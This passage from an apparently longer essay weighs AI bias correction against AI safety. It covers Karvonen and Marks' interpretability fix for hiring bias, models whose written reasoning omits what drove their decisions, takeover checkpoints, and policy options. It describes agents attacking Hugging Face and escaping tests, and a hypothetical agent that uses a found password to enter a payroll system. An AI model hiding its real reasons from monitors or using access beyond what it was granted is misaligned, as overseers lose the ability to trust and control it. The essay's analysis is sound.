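We can test the idea on a real case. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) corrected hiring bias in language models using interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers have developed interpretability largely to make advanced AI safer. Samuel Marks works at Anthropic, and Adam Karvonen had a grant from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research.

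One study changed the names and pronouns on 111 real résumés from people in information technology to suggest a black or white man or woman. Language models then decided whom to interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, two of which explicitly warned against both favouring and disfavouring disadvantaged groups.

In the simple version of the test, the instructions kept the gaps close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the racial gap for one model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the gap, but it came back when they were told to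 accept only the top 10 percent of candidates.

Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity from Meta's careers page was causing the bias, but the bias persisted when they deleted that language.

The models' explanations did not help in finding the cause. Claude 4 Sonnet gave opposite decisions on 63 résumés depending on the applicant's apparent race or sex, and none of its explanations mentioned either. In one case, it recommended interviewing "Tamika Williams" and called her skills from government work transferable, but it rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mostly in government and the military. The gap across all the résumés was too large to be due to chance, although a single pair like this could be.

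**The repair.** As a language model reads text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks recorded the average activations for passages about white and black people, and used the difference, after some rescaling, to find a direction that tracks race. They did the same for sex. Their edit moves each activation to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. If *v* is the list of activations, *u* the direction and *b* the midpoint, the edited list is

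*v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*.

For example, if passages about white people average 3 along the race direction and passages about black people average 1, the edit sets the value to 2 for every passage. Karvonen and Marks applied this edit to every word or word fragment at every layer of the model, for both race and sex.

After the repair, the gaps were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The directions came from a separate set of artificial examples, but the repair also worked when names were removed and the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network at a historically black college, a case that hiding names would not have fixed.

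The edit lowered scores on a general test of knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. It also raised the share of candidates that Gemma-3 12B accepted in the realistic test from 53.5 to 67 percent. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't easily explain all of this 13.5-point rise. Closing a 12-point racial gap by raising the lower group would lift the average by 6 points, and closing an equally large gender gap would add another 6. The edit probably made this model more lenient in general.

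Karvonen and Marks tried the repair on only four models, all of them open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. They considered only two races and two sexes, left out detailed job descriptions, and didn't follow any real employer's decisions. In a forum post about the study, *Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought*, Karvonen says he didn't compare the repair with further training, so it may not be the best remedy.

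### What did safety researchers learn from it?

The study is good evidence that safety research can help people who face bias. If fear of future AI leads people to fund interpretability research, job applicants may benefit. But Alder's directors claimed that correcting bias would help with future AI, and the evidence for that is weaker.

The most useful lesson is that the reasoning a model writes out before it acts can leave out what drove its decision. This matters for monitoring because some safety researchers hope to catch dangerous plans by reading that reasoning. Karvonen and Marks found such omissions in ordinary models that nobody had trained to hide anything. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* provides similar evidence from five models, in which bias in the written reasoning was only loosely related to bias in the answers.

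Karvonen's post gives a reason to be cautious about extending this to a takeover. A model can judge a résumé in a single step and make up a justification afterwards, but a complicated plan to escape from a data centre might be impossible without written reasoning. He thinks monitoring that reasoning could still miss simpler sabotage, such as an AI research assistant quietly ignoring a promising experiment.

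Removing race was also unusually easy, because everyone knew which two traits the model should ignore and could collect examples of each. Nobody has comparable examples of a machine whose goal is to take over the world. The method may be less useful for dangers people can't describe as exactly.

A commenter on the post doubted that this was a failure, arguing that companies would rather have a model that leaned slightly against white men than risk a scandal about the opposite, so they might have little reason to change it. This may be true of the companies that build the models. But an employer who has told the model not to favour anyone isn't getting what it asked for, and may be breaking the law if the model does. The phrase "what people intend" is also vague, because the developer, the employer and the applicant may intend different things.

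Alder's directors can therefore claim that some biases are worth studying for the sake of future safety, but not that all are. Once researchers have learned what they can from one biased hiring program, they learn very little from the next hundred, even though each rejects different women.

### Can rules on bias help against graver dangers?

Officials who learn to demand records from the makers of hiring software might later be better at demanding them from an AI laboratory. Similarly, a city that trains restaurant inspectors gains staff who know how to make surprise visits and defend fines in court, even though they aren't qualified to inspect nuclear plants.

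This argument assumes that the rules apply to the right people at the right time. New York City's bias audits cover tools that employers use, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. An auditor comparing how often a program selects men and women would also not be looking for stolen passwords. More general safeguards do carry over, such as the power to inspect, protection for whistleblowers and a habit of publishing results.

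In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp suggest a longer route to collapse. They write for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions. They argue that human rights violations can weaken democracy, that weak democracies may fail to cooperate, and that countries that can't cooperate can't deal with threats to human existence. They consider this about as plausible as collapse caused by misaligned AI.

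Public trust probably does matter for any policy on AI, and a government whose tax office has ruined thousands of families will find it harder to win that trust. But the argument depends on all three steps happening. If each had a 1 in 5 chance of following from the one before, the chance of all three would be 1 in 125, and one hiring program would account for a tiny part of that small risk. The argument is a better reason to protect courts, elections and regulators than to correct any particular bias.

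### Could work on present problems be enough?

Some critics of AI safety think society can prevent a catastrophe by dealing with the problems it already has. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues conclude that by attending to what is more probable "we may very well prevent the improbable". Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct two arguments of this kind.

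The argument from human frailty starts from the claim that AI can threaten human existence only if people are careless, greedy, ignorant or malicious. If so, we can reduce the danger by reducing those failings or limiting the damage they do. We already have good reasons to do that, because the same failings cause harm today. We therefore have little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligent machine takes over.

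Part of this is right. Better communication inside OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face would have helped, whatever one thinks about extinction.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that we may have to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most. A hospital can reduce infections by having staff wash their hands, but someone still has to study the bacteria. They also doubt that human failings are always to blame, since several research groups might each act carefully and still produce results that are dangerous when combined. A defender could call the failure to foresee this a human failing too, but if every disaster counts as one, "reduce human failings" means no more than "prevent disasters" and gives no guidance about where to spend money.

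They add that people may not be able to overcome their failings well enough. Hinton and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, disagree so strongly about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong. If leading experts can be that wrong, it would be rash to rely on everyone else's good judgement.

### Checkpoints on the way to catastrophe

The other argument is that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous machine. They could decide not to build it, keep control of the electricity, chips and factories it needs, refuse to automate the whole economy, keep it away from weapons, or switch it off if it misbehaved.

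Richards and colleagues emphasise how much AI depends on people to mine the metals, build the power stations and lay the cables. They think a superintelligent machine would understand this and want to preserve us, much as we want to preserve the plants that produce our oxygen. It could do without us only if machines had taken over all of that work, which would take a long time and give us many opportunities to reconsider.

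Swoboda and colleagues think most of these checkpoints would fail once a superintelligent machine existed, because it could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks and copy itself to many places. This reply partly relies on a definition, since a machine that is far better than people at almost everything will also be better at getting past their defences. Whether anyone can build such a machine is a separate question. But the attack on Hugging Face supports a weaker version of the reply, because it showed that a checkpoint can fail without anyone choosing to open it.

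They are more hopeful about the decision whether to build the machine, but think that developers might not recognise a dangerous system in advance and that competitors might not agree to stop. No laboratory joined the pause that the 2023 letter proposed, for example, though the pauses of 2026 are a reason for slightly more optimism.

The number of checkpoints can also be misleading. Suppose there are five, each with a 10 percent chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 1 in 100,000. But suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a reckless race between countries, in which each checkpoint would fail 80 percent of the time. Without a race, each would fail about 2 percent of the time. Each checkpoint's overall failure rate is still about 10 percent, but the chance that all five fail is now about 3.3 percent (0.1 × 0.8⁵), more than 3,000 times higher.

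Even if the checkpoints are good ones, correcting bias does little to protect them. A fair hiring program, for example, doesn't keep machines away from weapons. Richards and colleagues offer a better example, which is manipulation. They want people to learn to resist AI-assisted scams and to have software that helps. These measures might also make it harder for a future system to persuade people to work for it. They also accept that some research on existential risk, such as detecting manipulative behaviour, would have immediate benefits.

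### Which measures serve both purposes?

The table compares seven measures that governments could adopt. "Future risk" here means mainly loss of control over powerful systems.

| Measure | Justified by present harms? | Justified by future risk? | Where the two conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yes | Yes, if auditors also test for dangerous behaviour | Good results on bias may reassure people about dangers nobody tested for |
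| Incident reporting | Yes | Yes | Hardly at all, except over what counts as an incident |
| Liability | Yes, because victims can claim compensation | Partly, because nobody could sue after extinction | Fear of lawsuits may stop engineers from writing dangers down |
| Anti-discrimination testing | Yes | Only weakly, as practice in testing | It uses money and staff that could test for other dangers |
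| Capability thresholds (extra duties for the most able models) | Only weakly | Yes | Simple programs that ruin lives may be exempt |
| Limits on open weights | Partly, where they prevent misuse | Yes, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it | Outsiders find it harder to study and repair bias |
| Pauses in training | Only weakly, because existing programs keep running | Yes, if the leading laboratories all comply | Fairer models may arrive later |

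Incident reporting is the measure both sides have the most reason to support. It can reveal hidden discrimination, and it can record near misses, which are some of the best evidence about loss of control. The two sides would still have to agree on what companies must report. A rule limited to events that injured someone or damaged property would miss an agent that escaped its test without causing harm, and a rule limited to security failures would miss a program that marked women down.

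The conflict is sharpest over open weights. Richards and colleagues warn that limiting the release of models and data could hinder rules on transparency and monopoly. Karvonen and Marks found bias in commercial models from the outside, but could repair only the models whose internal numbers they could change. If governments had banned all open-weight models, an independent researcher like Karvonen would have needed a company's permission to make those repairs. A possible compromise is to restrict only the most powerful models and give approved researchers access to whatever else they need, but those researchers would then depend on whoever grants the approval.

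Capability thresholds conflict with efforts to correct bias mainly when they are the only rule. The Dutch program caused harm with a risk score, and no threshold designed for the most advanced models would have covered it. A legislature can pass a separate law for such programs, and the only obstacle is its limited time.

### Agreeing on the measure but not the reason

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose that the two communities cooperate through an incompletely theorized agreement. Sunstein used this idea in constitutional law to explain how judges can agree on a decision without agreeing on the principle behind it. In AI policy, one person could support incident reports because she worries about discrimination, and another because he worries about takeover. Stix and Maas think the differences between the communities may be overstated, and that cooperation is possible even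 if they aren't.

Such an agreement works best while the measure is simple. Once someone has to decide which incidents a limited staff should investigate, each side's reasons for supporting the measure matter again. This is still an improvement, since the two sides would be arguing over how to run an office that might not otherwise exist.

In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher also want the two sides to talk more productively. They suggest assessing a particular risk separately from the politics of risk. One could then ask how likely an AI takeover is without also asking who gains from talking about it. They warn that if people can't have this discussion, society may manage neither kind of risk.

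Müller and Spielkamp agree that work on bias and work on safety could inform each other in theory, but they think this stops happening when longtermists let the number of possible future people outweigh every present harm. However, people can agree on incident reports without ranking all the world's problems.

In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh favor a broader meaning of "AI safety". They think tying the term to existential risk excludes researchers with other motives, misleads the public about what the field does, and makes people who doubt forecasts of that risk resist safety measures in general. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. The largest group dealt with errors and unusual cases in data, and only a few discussed extinction directly. They suggest treating AI safety as a continuation of safety engineering in fields such as aviation and medicine.

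The review probably overstates how broad the field is, for much the same reasons as Roytburg and Miller's count of papers. Its search terms included "robust", and it left out most unreviewed work. But the proposal doesn't depend on the count. An engineer who tests whether a medical program still works at a new hospital is making AI safer, whatever she thinks about superintelligence. A broader name could bring her together with people who study escaping agents, though it wouldn't settle how to divide funding between them.

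### What Alder and Birch would do next

Suppose both firms now review all their software. Each uses a spreadsheet, written by hand in 2009, that deducts points for gaps in employment. This puts mothers at a disadvantage, though the gaps have nothing to do with how well anyone does the job. Birch's directors delete the rule. Alder's directors have no reason to, because the spreadsheet will never become more powerful, it does exactly what its author wrote, and no regulator will learn anything from it about future AI.

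Both firms are also trying out an AI agent that arranges interviews. One night at each firm, the agent finds a password in a shared folder and uses it to open the payroll system. It changes nothing, and all the applicants get their interviews on time. Alder's directors shut the agent down, report the incident to its developer and refuse to use it again until someone can explain what happened. Birch's directors ask whether the agent treated any applicants unfairly. When they learn that it didn't, they change the password and let the agent continue.
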